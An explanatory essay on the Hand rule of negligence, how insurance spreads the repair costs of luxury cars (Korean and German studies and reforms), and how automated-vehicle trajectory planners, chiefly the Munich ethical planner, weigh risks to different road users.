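In January 1944, six barges broke away from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted the mooring lines. One barge, the Anna C, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. But the attendant who should have been on board had left 21 hours before the barges broke loose, so nobody noticed the leak, and the Anna C sank with its cargo of flour.

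The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability $P$ that the barge will break away, the gravity $L$ of the injury if she does, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. An owner who skips a precaution is liable if

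$$B < P \times L$$

Whether a barge needs an attendant on board depends on the circumstances. A storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger, but an attendant has to go ashore sometimes, because the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Crews were constantly moving barges in and out of this stretch of the river during the short January days, so the court thought it fair to expect someone on board during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

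Lawyers call this test the Hand rule. Few precautions on the road remove a danger completely, so it is more useful to compare the cost of a precaution with how much it lowers the expected loss. Suppose a driver is backing out of a tight parking space beside an empty car. Going slowly takes an extra 30 seconds, worth 10 pence if the driver's time is worth £12 an hour, and cuts the chance of a scrape from four in 10,000 to two in 10,000. If a scrape would cost £400 to repair, going slowly saves 8 pence on average, which is less than the 10 pence it costs. If the repair would cost £2,000, going slowly saves 40 pence on average, so under the rule the driver has a duty to do it.

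A further 30 seconds of care might reduce the chance to one in 10,000. Beside the costlier car, this saves another 20 pence on average and uses another 10 pence worth of time, so it is also worth doing. The driver should therefore spend an extra minute getting out beside the costlier car and no extra time beside the cheaper one.

This rule treats the boss's car the same as the stranger's if they are the same model. The price of a car matters much less once people might get hurt. Suppose a child could be behind the car, and going slowly cuts the chance of an injury valued at £1 million by one in a million. That reduction alone is worth £1, ten times the cost of the first 30 seconds, so the driver should go slowly whatever is parked alongside.

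### Whether drivers keep away from luxury cars

Most drivers have insurance that pays the other party's repair bill, so the Hand rule is a better guide to how much care they ought to take than to how much they have a financial reason to take. A collision costs them money mainly by raising next year's premium. Korea is a good place to study whether drivers take more care around expensive cars, because its insurance rules make a collision with one unusually likely to raise that premium.

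Korean law, like that of many countries, divides the cost of an accident according to each driver's share of the fault. Park and Han (2017), in *Externalities From Driving Luxury Cars*, show that the driver less at fault can therefore owe more. In their example, a luxury car and an economy car scratch each other, and repairs cost $5,000 for the luxury car and $100 for the economy car. The luxury driver is 90% at fault and owes 90% of $100, which is $90. The economy driver is only 10% at fault, for not driving defensively enough, but owes 10% of $5,000, which is $500. If the luxury car's repairs had also cost $100, the economy driver would have owed $10.

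In most countries, the insurance surcharge after an accident depends only on how many accidents a driver has had. When Park and Han wrote, the Korean surcharge also depended on how much the insurer had paid out. A collision with an economy car might leave a driver's next premium unchanged, while the same collision with a luxury car would very likely raise it. Park and Han therefore thought people might keep their distance from luxury cars, which would reduce accidents and offset some of the higher repair costs.

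To find out, they followed individual policyholders' insurance claims over several years as the number of luxury cars on Korean roads grew. They estimated separately how often drivers made claims and how much each claim cost. A 1% increase in luxury cars raised the cost of property damage per claim by 1.9 to 2.6%, but accidents did not become more or less frequent. They also found no significant effect on the cost of injuries.

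An unchanged accident rate is weak evidence that drivers took no extra care. If luxury cars made up 5% of traffic and drivers hit them half as often as other cars, the total number of collisions would fall by only about 2.5%. Other influences on the accident rate could easily hide a change that small.

The cost per claim is more revealing. The 1% increase in luxury cars most likely means one more luxury car in every hundred cars, since a 1% relative increase in a small group could hardly raise the average cost by 2%. Park and Han report that repairs to foreign cars in Korea cost more than three times as much as repairs to domestic ones. If drivers hit luxury cars as often as other cars, replacing one ordinary car in a hundred with a car three times as expensive to repair should raise the average claim by about 2%. If they hit luxury cars half as often, it should rise by about 1%. The actual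 increase of 2% fits the first case better.

This rough calculation can't rule out that drivers take some extra care around luxury cars. If luxury cars were five times as expensive to repair, drivers could hit them half as often and the average claim would still rise by 2%. Owners of luxury cars may also drive more miles, or in busier places, which would hide other people's caution. But a large effect looks unlikely, even in a country where the insurance rules rewarded keeping away from expensive cars.

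### The cost that owners put on other drivers

Expensive cars raise other drivers' insurance premiums unless those drivers have fewer collisions with them. Economists call this an externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on others. Park and Han estimated it at $139 million to $196 million a year across Korea, or about $7 to $10 per driver. If luxury-car owners had paid all of it, each would have owed $312 to $441 more.

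Flåm and Wolfstetter (2015), in *Liability Insurance and Choice of Cars*, illustrate the idea with a story they admit is somewhat stylised. Before German reunification, most East Germans drove cheap cars such as the Trabant. Then their richer neighbours bought Mercedes. Trabant owners drove as they always had, but now risked damaging much more expensive cars, so their insurance premiums rose. Mercedes owners, surrounded by Trabants, paid comparatively little for liability cover. In effect, Trabant owners subsidised Mercedes owners, which gave everyone another reason to get rid of the Trabant.

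Sieg and Wigger (2025), in *The vehicle value externality*, turn this into a sum of money for present-day Germany. In their model all drivers are alike. Each has a car worth $v$ and in an accident can expect to lose a fraction $\alpha$ of that value, plus injuries worth $h$, so the expected damage to one driver is $d = \alpha v + h$. The chance of being in an accident with $k$ cars is $p_k$, and each driver involved is responsible for an equal share, $1/k$, of the total damage. Driver $i$ can therefore expect to lose

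$$l_i = \sum_k \frac{1}{k}\,p_k\,d_i \;+\; \sum_k \frac{k-1}{k}\,p_k\,d_{-i}$$

where $d_i$ is the damage to driver $i$ and $d_{-i}$ is the damage to each of the others. The first sum is driver $i$'s share of the damage to their own car and person, and the second is their share of everyone else's. In a two-car accident each driver pays half of both.

Now suppose driver $i$ buys a car worth one euro more. In any accident the expected damage to that car rises by $\alpha$. Driver $i$ pays only $1/k$ of the increase, and the others pay the remaining $(k-1)/k$. In a single-car accident nobody else pays anything, in a two-car accident the other driver pays half, and in a three-car accident the other two pay two-thirds. Adding this up over all kinds of accident and over the whole value of the car gives the externality:

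$$x_i = \alpha v_i \sum_k \frac{k-1}{k}\,p_k$$

Sieg and Wigger had no direct figures for $\alpha$ or for the part of liability premiums that pays for damage to other cars. They used the premium for comprehensive insurance, $\pi^c$, which pays for the damage that drivers cause to their own cars. In a competitive market it should equal $\alpha v \sum_k p_k / k$. Dividing one expression by the other removes both $\alpha$ and $v$:

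$$x = \frac{\sum_k \frac{k-1}{k}\,p_k}{\sum_k \frac{1}{k}\,p_k}\;\pi^c$$

The remaining input is the relative frequency of each kind of accident. In 2021, Germany had 63,684 single-car accidents, 175,765 with two cars, 16,745 with three and 2,850 with four. Sieg and Wigger ignored larger pile-ups, which are rare. These figures give a numerator of about 101,200 and a denominator of about 157,900, so the ratio is 0.64. Multiplying this by the average comprehensive premium of 324 euros gives an externality of about 207 euros per car per year. For around 48 million cars, the total is about 10 billion euros a year, or a quarter of one per cent of German GDP.

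The 207 euros is what a car of average value costs other drivers. This cost is proportional to the car's value, so a car worth twice the average would cost them about 414 euros.

The estimate depends on several simplifications. It treats drivers as identical, but insurers charge them according to age, experience and where they live, so the figure can only be an average. Premiums also include a profit margin, typically 2 to 20%, which Sieg and Wigger leave in because other drivers pay it too when an expensive car pushes up their premiums. Comprehensive policies also cover theft and hail, which have nothing to do with other drivers, and this makes the estimate too high.

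Sieg and Wigger's estimate of the externality, 10 billion euros, seems too low because of how they count accidents. Their model needs the chance that a given driver will be in a two-car accident. Every such accident involves two drivers, but they use the number of accidents without doubling it. Weighting each accident by the number of cars in it raises the ratio from 0.64 to 0.84 and the externality to about 272 euros per car, or 13 billion euros in total. The 10 billion figure is best taken as a rough estimate.

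The model also assumes that a car's value does not affect its chance of being in an accident. If drivers kept farther from expensive cars, repair bills would be lower, but everyone else would lose time protecting the owners' paintwork. Insurance data would not include that lost time.

### A company that minimises its own liability

A human driver can only guess how much a nearby car would cost to repair. The operator of an automated fleet could look up the model, estimate the repair cost and include it in the cars' cost function. Whether that would produce the care the Hand rule requires depends on whose costs the company counts.

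In *Amoral Machines*, Bryan Casey (2017) argues that a company out to maximise profit will program its cars to minimise its liability rather than harm. He draws on the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who is indifferent to ethics but anxious to avoid paying damages or going to jail. Such a company counts only the costs it expects to pay, whereas the Hand rule concerns the costs of an accident to society.

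In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road in front of an automated car. The car can hit them, or swerve and overturn, injuring its one passenger. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm its cars cause, so swerving is cheaper because it leaves one victim to compensate instead of five. Some places instead excuse a company from paying if the victims' own carelessness contributed to the accident. There the teenagers would get nothing for the same injuries, while the passenger would still have a claim, so hitting the teenagers is cheaper.

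The same reasoning applies to scraped paint. If the company had to pay the full repair bill every time, its calculation would match the Hand rule's, and its cars would take more care around costlier ones. But suppose the car in the parking example that would cost £2,000 to repair is so far over the line that its owner would bear 90% of the blame. A scrape would still cost society £2,000, but the company would pay only £200. Going slowly for 30 seconds would then save the company 4 pence instead of 40, less than the 10 pence of time it would use, so its car would not slow down.

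Casey cites Tesla's Autopilot system as evidence that companies already think this way, since on some roads it keeps closely to the legal speed limit instead of a speed that engineers have worked out to be morally best. This is not strong evidence, because a company that cared deeply about safety might follow the speed limit too.

Companies also worry about their reputations. In 2016, a Mercedes executive implied that the firm's automated cars would save their occupants even if pedestrians died as a result. Within days, the company insisted that he had been misquoted and that it wanted the highest possible safety for all road users. Casey acknowledges that bad publicity, insurance and uncertainty about what courts will do also matter, but thinks these make the calculation more complicated without making it more ethical. He proposes that voters change the law until the cheapest choice is also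 the right one.

Damages for injuries raise a more serious problem than repair bills, because American courts base these damages partly on what the victim would have earned. For someone with no earnings record, such as a child, courts often use statistical tables of wages, life expectancy and years of work. Many of these tables are separated by sex, and some by race. In *Torts and Discrimination*, Avraham and Yuracko (2017) argue that this leads to lower awards for women and black people, which gives companies an incentive to expose them to more danger.

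*Is Race- and Sex-Based Targeting Efficient?* (Avraham 2015), an earlier draft, explains why a delivery company such as FedEx might drive more slowly in white neighbourhoods. Courts apply the same standard of care everywhere, but incomes, and therefore damages, are usually higher in those neighbourhoods. Slow driving delays deliveries, so the company also has a reason to send more of its vans through black neighbourhoods, where they can go faster. Suppose that slowing down on a street costs the company $1.50 a trip and cuts the chance of a serious injury by one in a million. Slowing down is worth it where the expected award is $2 million, because it saves $2 a trip in expected damages, but not where the award is $1 million, because it saves only $1.

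An automated fleet could produce the same pattern without anyone programming its cars to recognise rich people, if its planner set the speed in each district based on the company's past payouts there.

Ronen Avraham's FedEx example is hypothetical, as is his example of a school-bus company that sends its safest buses to white boys' schools. He concedes that deliberate targeting by a company is hard to prove without a leaked memo, and turns to evidence of racial disparities in health care, pollution and lead paint. These disparities show that some groups bear more harm, but not that companies set their drivers' speed by expected damages. He also cites a RAND study of 9,000 civil jury trials in the Chicago area between 1959 and 1979, in which black plaintiffs were awarded about three-quarters as much as comparable white plaintiffs, but notes that the evidence on race is limited and mixed.

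The legal scholar Hylton (2015), in *Tort Damages and Discrimination*, agrees that such awards can make someone a victim twice, once when they are injured and again when they are compensated, but he is not convinced that this is a failing of the Hand rule. The rule multiplies a probability by whatever loss a court supplies, and the discrimination enters through that loss. Avraham's own remedy keeps the rule but blends the tables, so that a black girl and a white boy with the same injury have the same predicted earnings. That would remove much of the incentive based on race and sex, but not the incentive based on income, because an adult with a high salary could still claim more than one with a low salary.

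A company also has less incentive to prevent crashes if it might be unable to pay the damages. Widen (2022), in *Highly Automated Vehicles & Discrimination Against Low-Income Persons*, criticises rules that let companies test automated vehicles on public roads without a reasonable level of insurance. For a small firm with few assets and little insurance, a $10 million award is no worse than a smaller one that would also bankrupt it, so the firm would have too little reason to design its planner to avoid the worst crashes, whoever the victims were.

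### Who should pay for an expensive bumper

Even without discriminatory tables, care that rises with the price of a car mostly benefits people who can afford expensive ones. Other drivers have to wait or drive more slowly, and cheaper cars get more scrapes. The Hand rule measures a loss in pounds, not by the hardship it causes. A £400 repair may be a serious problem for someone who needs an old car to get to work, while the owner of the £2,000 bumper may hardly notice the bill.

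Compensation answers part of this objection. If the person who scrapes the old car pays for the repair, its owner should not end up poorer because it was given less care. But money seldom makes up for all the trouble, and when fault is shared, the owner of the cheap car may have to pay a large part of the luxury car's repair bill. Compensation also doesn't help a cyclist who loses room because the automated car is keeping clear of an expensive one.

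Economists have mostly looked for ways to make owners of expensive cars pay more of the cost. Sieg and Wigger propose an annual levy based on a car's value, set so that the average payment equals the average externality. They point out that friends don't need such a levy, because a host can lock valuables away or ask guests to leave their children at home. A car owner can't make such arrangements with thousands of strangers.

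*고가·수입차 수리비, 다른 운전자도 나눠 부담⋯보험료·세금에 반영해야* (홍, 2026) describes a seminar in Seoul in August 2026 at which Son Seok-jun of the University of Tokyo estimated that an expensive car imposes external costs of about 10% of its price. He said that buyers in British Columbia had moved towards cheaper cars after the province raised its sales tax on expensive ones, to 20% for those priced above 150,000 Canadian dollars, and he put the best tax rate for Korea at 12%. Kim Young-hoon of the Korea Insurance Development Institute replied that higher premiums could not solve the problem while repair payments remained opaque and garages and rental firms had reason to inflate their bills.

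A tax changes who pays and how many expensive cars people buy, but it does not make a bumper cheaper to replace, so the Hand rule would still call for more care around a taxed luxury car than around an ordinary one. A limit on the damages that the owner of an expensive car can claim could remove a company's incentive to take that extra care. If the driver in the parking example could never owe more than £400, a company minimising its liability would treat both cars alike, and the luxury car's owner would have to insure the remaining £1,600. The repair would still cost £2,000, so society would give up some worthwhile care in return for more equal treatment.

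Flåm and Wolfstetter consider a more radical option, no-fault insurance, in which all drivers insure their own cars and nobody pays for anyone else's. The Trabbi owner would no longer pay for the Mercedes. But drivers who never pay for damage to others have less reason to be careful around any car.

The Korean researcher Hwang Hyun-ah has argued against both limiting claims and raising liability premiums for expensive cars. Oh's *Insurance Research Institute "Raising Car Insurance Premiums Because They Are Expensive"* reports figures that show why people want change. In 2020, owners of imported cars paid 465 billion won in premiums and received 1,125 billion in payouts, 242% of what they paid, compared with 78% for domestic cars. Hwang replied that civil law compensates people for their actual loss, so anyone who objects to larger payouts for expensive cars is really objecting to that principle.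 She also pointed out that a liability surcharge would go to the luxury owner's insurer, even though the other driver's insurer pays for the luxury car's repairs.

Korea has nevertheless moved some of the cost onto owners of expensive cars. Ki's *Up to 15 Million Won Liability for Drunk Driving Accidents* describes a 2020 plan to raise the maximum surcharge on cars with high repair costs from 15% to 23%. A reform in July 2023 dealt with nearly the same case that Park and Han had described. Asia Economy's *High-End Car Accident Repair Costs Cannot Be Passed On* gives the regulator's example, in which the driver of an expensive car was 90% at fault. The damage came to 2 million won for the other car and 100 million for the expensive one, so the expensive car's driver owed 1.8 million won and the other driver owed 10 million. Premiums rose only after payouts above 2 million won, so only the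 driver who was 10% at fault got the surcharge.

Under the new rule, the driver of the expensive car gets an extra penalty point that raises the premium, and the other driver gets half a point and no immediate surcharge. The rule applies only when the payout by the driver less at fault is over 2 million won and more than three times the other's. A car counts as expensive if its model costs over 80 million won new on average and at least 20% more than average to repair. In practice, repairs to expensive cars cost far more than that, averaging 4.1 million won against 1.3 million for other cars.

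The reform left the two drivers' liability to each other unchanged, so the insurer of the driver less at fault still pays the 10 million won. But it changed the reason for caution that Park and Han had identified. Drivers no longer face an immediate surcharge when someone in a luxury car runs into them. They still face one if they cause the collision themselves, so they keep a financial reason to take care in the accidents they can best prevent.

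Later Korean reforms have aimed at costs in general. *보험정책동향*, a briefing by the law firm Hwawoo, reports that the government announced in August 2025 that insurers would base repair payments on the cheapest suitable new parts, including certified alternatives to the manufacturer's own. Owners could pay for a policy that guaranteed the manufacturer's parts, and cars less than five years old would get them anyway. Because that exemption covers new luxury cars, the plan does little to reduce the cost of replacing the most expensive bumpers. The most recent change, in force since September 10, 2026, concerns medical treatment rather than a car's value. It requires outside doctors to review long courses of treatment for minor injuries, which could lower premiums by about 3%, according to *내달 10일부터 '8주룰' 도입…車보험료 3% 인하 기대* (이, 2026).

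The number of cars that are expensive to repair keeps growing. Jun (2026), in *Tesla boom raises concerns over Korean auto insurers' loss ratios*, reports that Korean insurers covered 911,797 electric cars in the first half of 2026, up from 182,957 in 2021. Claims on electric cars came to 105.1% of premiums, compared with 85.6% for other cars, partly because imported models such as Tesla's are expensive to repair and partly because electric cars have more accidents. The average premium for an electric car was still falling.

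## How a planner weighs risks to different road users

An automated car can take account of what a nearby vehicle would cost to repair, or of anything else about the vehicles and people around it, only if its planner's cost function includes a weight for that factor. In a narrow street, the weight can shift risk onto somebody else, and a simple calculation shows how much.

### What a weight does to a path

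Suppose an automated car has to pass between two stationary cars, with 2 metres of clearance to divide between them. No car follows its planned path exactly, so assume for illustration that the chance of touching a stationary car at a planned clearance of $d$ metres is $e^{-d/0.2}$, which halves with every extra 14 centimetres. With a metre planned on each side, the automated car would touch each stationary car about 6.7 times in 1,000 passes. Real automated cars would touch them far less often, but these numbers are easier to follow.

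A planner that counts every contact equally keeps to the middle. If a contact with the car on the left counts five times as much, the planner looks for the left-hand clearance $d$ that minimises

$$5\,e^{-d/0.2} + e^{-(2-d)/0.2}$$

The sum is lowest where contact on the right is five times as likely as contact on the left. This happens at $d = 1 + 0.1\ln 5$, or about 1.16 metres, so the weight moves the path 16 centimetres to the right.

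| Per 1,000 passes | Down the middle | Left car counts five times |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with the left car | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Contacts with the right car | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| All contacts | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| Repair costs at £400 for either car | £5,390 | £7,230 |
| Repair costs at £2,000 for the left car and £400 for the right | £16,170 | £12,050 |

The left car's risk of contact falls to 0.45 times its former level, the right car's rises to 2.24 times, and total contacts rise by 34%. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on the reason for the weight. If the left car costs five times as much to repair, expected repair costs fall by 25%, and the move would be justified under the Hand rule. If the left car is the boss's and the right car is a stranger's of the same model, expected repair costs rise by 34% because the stranger's car is hit more than twice as often.

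If a cyclist is on the right instead, and contact with the cyclist counts 100 times as much as contact with an ordinary car, the planner leaves the cyclist 1.46 metres and the car on the left 0.54 metres. If the weight on contact with that car is then multiplied by five, the path again moves 16 centimetres towards the cyclist, whose risk again rises to 2.24 times its former level. In this model, a higher weight on the cyclist gives them more room to begin with, but their risk still rises by the same proportion when the weight on the car increases.

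### How the Munich planner estimates risk

A working planner must handle moving traffic and account for injuries as well as scrapes. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe one built at the Technical University of Munich in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* and have published its code.

The Munich planner first generates many possible trajectories and estimates the risk that each would bring to every road user it has detected. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity, according to whether the car could physically drive them, whether they avoid a collision and whether their risk is acceptable. It then scores the trajectories in the highest level that isn't empty. The car starts to drive the one with the lowest score, and the planner begins again. According to Geisslinger's dissertation on the planner, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework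 for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), each plan covers two seconds and the planner makes ten a second.

The risk to a road user is the probability of a collision, $p$, multiplied by the harm it would do, $H$. A neural network predicts each road user's position at each moment as a bell-shaped distribution around the most likely path. From this, the planner calculates $p$ as the probability that the road user and the automated car will overlap.

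The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a road user's speed. For a collision between road users $A$ and $B$, with masses $m$, speeds $v$ and an angle $\alpha$ between their directions, the change for $A$ is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,u}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad \text{where}\quad u^2 = v_A^2 - 2v_A v_B\cos\alpha + v_B^2$$

Here $u$ is the speed of one party relative to the other. Their changes in speed add up to $u$, and the lighter party's change is larger. If a 1,500-kilogram automated car and a 1,000-kilogram car meet head-on at 5 metres per second each, the lighter car's speed changes by 6 metres per second and the heavier one's by 4. If the automated car hit a cyclist at the same relative speed, and the cyclist and bicycle together weighed 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed would change by 9.4 metres per second.

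The planner turns this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{where}\quad z = c_1\Delta v + c_{\text{area}} - c_0$$

$H$ is the probability that the crash seriously injures someone, meaning level three or higher on a standard medical scale of injuries. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients $c_0$ and $c_1$ from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The coefficient $c_{\text{area}}$ accounts for which part of a vehicle is hit. In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side did more harm than impacts on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger and colleagues gave both sides the same coefficient so that the planner would not steer crashes towards passengers.

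The formula leaves out age, gender and all other personal traits, which European rules forbid a car to weigh when lives are at risk. It also leaves out damage to property, because Geisslinger and colleagues give injuries clear priority. They do not try to rank injuries by deciding, for example, whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

The formula is least accurate for the gentlest contacts. Harm should be zero when the change in speed is zero, but the curve never quite reaches zero. Geisslinger considers this unimportant because he expects no collisions between two stationary objects. But a walking-pace scrape against the boss's car also falls near that end of the curve, as does a brush between two cars driving side by side at the same speed. The planner's estimate for such contacts mostly reflects the shape of the curve.

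These calculations give a risk for each moment of a trajectory. The planner uses only the highest, because the chances of hitting the same road user at successive moments are not independent, so adding them would count the same danger more than once.

### A limit on everyone's risk

Before comparing costs, the planner checks each trajectory against a maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed this limit but staying behind them would not, for example, the planner rules out overtaking, however much time it would save.

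The limit can't be absolute, because sometimes every available trajectory exceeds it. The car still has to do something, so the planner stops counting comfort and travel time and picks a trajectory on risk alone:

$$J_{\text{total}} = \begin{cases} J_{\text{risk}} + J_{\text{mobility}} + J_{\text{comfort}} & \text{if a valid trajectory exists} \\ J_{\text{risk}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for the limit. They want society to decide how much risk it will accept in exchange for mobility, and point out that it already does so when it sets speed limits, though without putting a number on the risk.

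A limit on the risk to each road user caps the effect of the weights, which a larger weight on the other side cannot do. In the two-car example, suppose the planner may not accept more than one contact in 100 passes with either neighbour. It must then leave the right-hand car at least 92 centimetres, so the fivefold weight can move the path by only 8 centimetres instead of 16, and total contacts rise by 8% instead of 34%. This resembles the effect of Koopman's separate safety thresholds, since no gain for one road user can justify breaching another's limit while a valid trajectory remains.

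### Four ways of comparing risks

Among the valid trajectories, the planner compares the distribution of risk as well as its size. If $R_i$ is the risk to road user $i$ and there are $n$ road users, the risk cost is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

with

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i, \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|,$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

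$J_B$ is the average risk, so minimising it minimises the total. $J_E$ is the average difference between two road users' risks. $J_M$ depends on the worst possible harm and ignores its probability, which is usually tiny. This would make $J_M$ much larger than the other terms, so Geisslinger and colleagues raise it to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1, since powers above 1 make numbers between 0 and 1 smaller. $J_R$ gives less weight to road users who are responsible for the danger.

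Geisslinger's dissertation gives examples of how each of the first three terms goes wrong when used alone. A planner that minimises total risk would give one person a 50% chance of the worst possible harm and another no risk, for a total of 0.5, rather than give both a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6, for a total of 0.6. Minimising differences in risk is worse still, because the planner would choose the worst harm with certainty for two people over a small chance of a slight injury for only one of them. A planner that looks only at the worst harm would choose certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 for two people over a 50% chance of the worst harm for each, even though the total risk is higher.

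Responsibility works differently. Combining $J_R$ with the average gives

$$\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1 - r_i)R_i$$

so a road user with a responsibility of 0.3 counts for 70% as much as one with none. Geisslinger and colleagues keep $r_i$ below 1 because at 1 the planner would ignore the person's risk in this sum, and above 1 it would score a trajectory better for endangering them.

A road user can acquire responsibility in three ways. The first is by breaking a traffic rule. The planner calculates everywhere each road user could physically and legally go, and assigns them responsibility for a possible collision outside that area. The second is by having more room to avoid a collision, as a driver does when they could run into the car in front. The third is by driving a motor vehicle. Every motor vehicle gets a small amount of responsibility for its mass, however well its driver behaves, because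 heavy vehicles make the road more dangerous.

Geisslinger and colleagues hope that counting responsibility will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. They concede that a planner can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger. They also leave the values of $r_i$ open, so nobody yet knows how much less a careless pedestrian would count.

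The factor $(1 - r_i)$ gives each road user an individual weight. A designer who wanted to favour a particular car, such as the boss's, could set its $r_i$ to −4, which would make it count five times as much as it would at $r_i = 0$. However, the published planner does not allow negative values, and a heavy luxury car would count slightly less than a small hatchback because of its mass.

### What happened in 2,000 simulations

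Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and invented traffic situations from several countries. They weighted the principles equally and compared the planner's results with those of two others, a "selfish" planner that minimised only the automated car's risk and a standard planner that ignored risk.

Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. The automated car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much less risk under the ethical one. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as a shift of risk from vulnerable people to the automated car, in which the risk to vulnerable people fell by more than the car's risk rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more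 risk than the car's occupants, because a collision hurts them more.

The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because total harm to road users outside the car was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for the main benefit still depends on the planner's own risk estimates.

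The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and did not react to the automated car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left responsibility out of the test. The fixed paths also distorted the results when Geisslinger later tested the risk limit. Harm on the 0-to-1 scale, added up over all 2,000 scenarios, fell 21%, from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 with a limit of one in 100,000. Tightening the limit to one in a million raised the total to 12.73. A car that slowed down to meet the stricter limit could be hit by simulated traffic that would have braked on a real road, where driving more slowly ought to reduce crashes.

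### The dispute over the principles

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), the critique is that some of the principles have been taken out of context and can directly oppose one another. *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a complaint about transparency, particularly about how the designers chose the principles, how the planner settles conflicts between them, and how its decisions relate to the law and social expectations.

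Geisslinger and colleagues trace their worst-harm term to John Rawls's theory of justice, in which a society arranges its basic institutions to benefit its worst-off members. Those members are badly off over their whole lives, whereas the planner's "worst-off" person is whoever would be hurt most in one possible collision, and could be a healthy, wealthy cyclist. There may be good reasons to protect that cyclist, but they don't come from Rawls's argument about institutions.

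The principles conflict, and Geisslinger's own examples depend on that. He combines them because each alone would sometimes give an absurd answer. A weighted sum resolves every conflict by calculation, but someone still has to justify the weights.

Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted a few months after the critique appeared, partly answers these objections. It compares ten principles from the literature and explains why the planner leaves some of them out. For example, choosing at random is a recognised way to be fair, but the car might have to drive a trajectory that the planner had already rated as worse. Asking for everyone's consent is impossible because the planner would have to do it ten times a second.

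Geisslinger used an online survey to choose the weights. Its 247 participants each answered nine questions about two people facing different probabilities and amounts of harm. They did not know which person they would be, an idea also borrowed from Rawls. Each answer ruled out some combinations of the three weights, and Geisslinger calculated the combination that best fitted each participant's choices. On average, people gave the most weight to reducing total risk and the least to equality.

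The result is a problem for the planner because Geisslinger also reports that the equality term seems to contribute most to protecting pedestrians and cyclists. The participants were not a representative sample, and their answers varied widely. Geisslinger admits that averaging their weights produces a compromise, not a consensus. He suggests that future surveys ask people which settings they could accept instead of which they would choose.

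Kirchmair and Paulo also argue that the people have to decide whom a car should save, whether they want to or not. They make this argument in their later book on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, which Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*.

Researchers can also use surveys to find out which considerations people think a planner should weigh. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people, all under 35, traffic scenarios and asked them to rate the relevance of considerations including physical harm, the legality of the car's action, social status and the cost of repairing the automated car. In one scenario, a car with failed brakes was heading towards a lawyer and a supermarket cashier. Ratings of physical harm, psychological harm, legality and the car's own repair cost differed significantly between life-or-death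 scenarios and ordinary driving. Gros and colleagues conclude that the weights may have to change with the level of danger. The Munich planner already does this crudely, by ignoring comfort and travel time when no trajectory meets its risk limit.

### Risk from the other driver's side

When an automated car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead, the manoeuvre may be safe according to the car's sensors, but the other driver did not see it coming and may be badly placed to react. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a planner should therefore estimate the risk from each road user's perspective, including how well that person can predict what the automated car will do.

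One objection to the Munich planner is that it uses only the automated car's point of view and ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt. The objection is right about prediction but goes too far on severity, because the planner's harm formula gives the lighter party a larger change in speed and treats cyclists and pedestrians separately from people inside vehicles.

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested three versions of a planner. The egoistic version minimised the automated car's own risk, the altruistic version only the risk to others, and the collective version the average of the two. They ran the planners in 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. Few good models exist of what other drivers can predict, so they set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high.

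Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the risk to its own car by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other would not give the overall change. But the average of the two risks was no higher than under the egoistic planner.

The altruistic planner had the worst overall result. It put its own car at considerable risk, yet other road users were not consistently much safer than under the collective planner. This is evidence against considering only the risk to other people, at least when a crash would harm both sides.

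Taking on more risk for others slowed the car only slightly. At the T-junctions, the collective planner tended to wait for an approaching vehicle, while the egoistic planner turned in front of it, but cars using the collective planner covered only about 1% less distance on average. When merging, the collective planner took a narrow gap if other drivers could predict the car's movements well, and otherwise slowed down and used a larger one. This difference in care has a physical reason, because drivers get more room when they can't tell what the car will do, regardless of who they are.

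As in the Munich tests, the other vehicles did not react to the automated car. The percentages also measure the planner's calculated risks rather than crashes, so they depend on uncertainties that Tolksdorf and colleagues chose.

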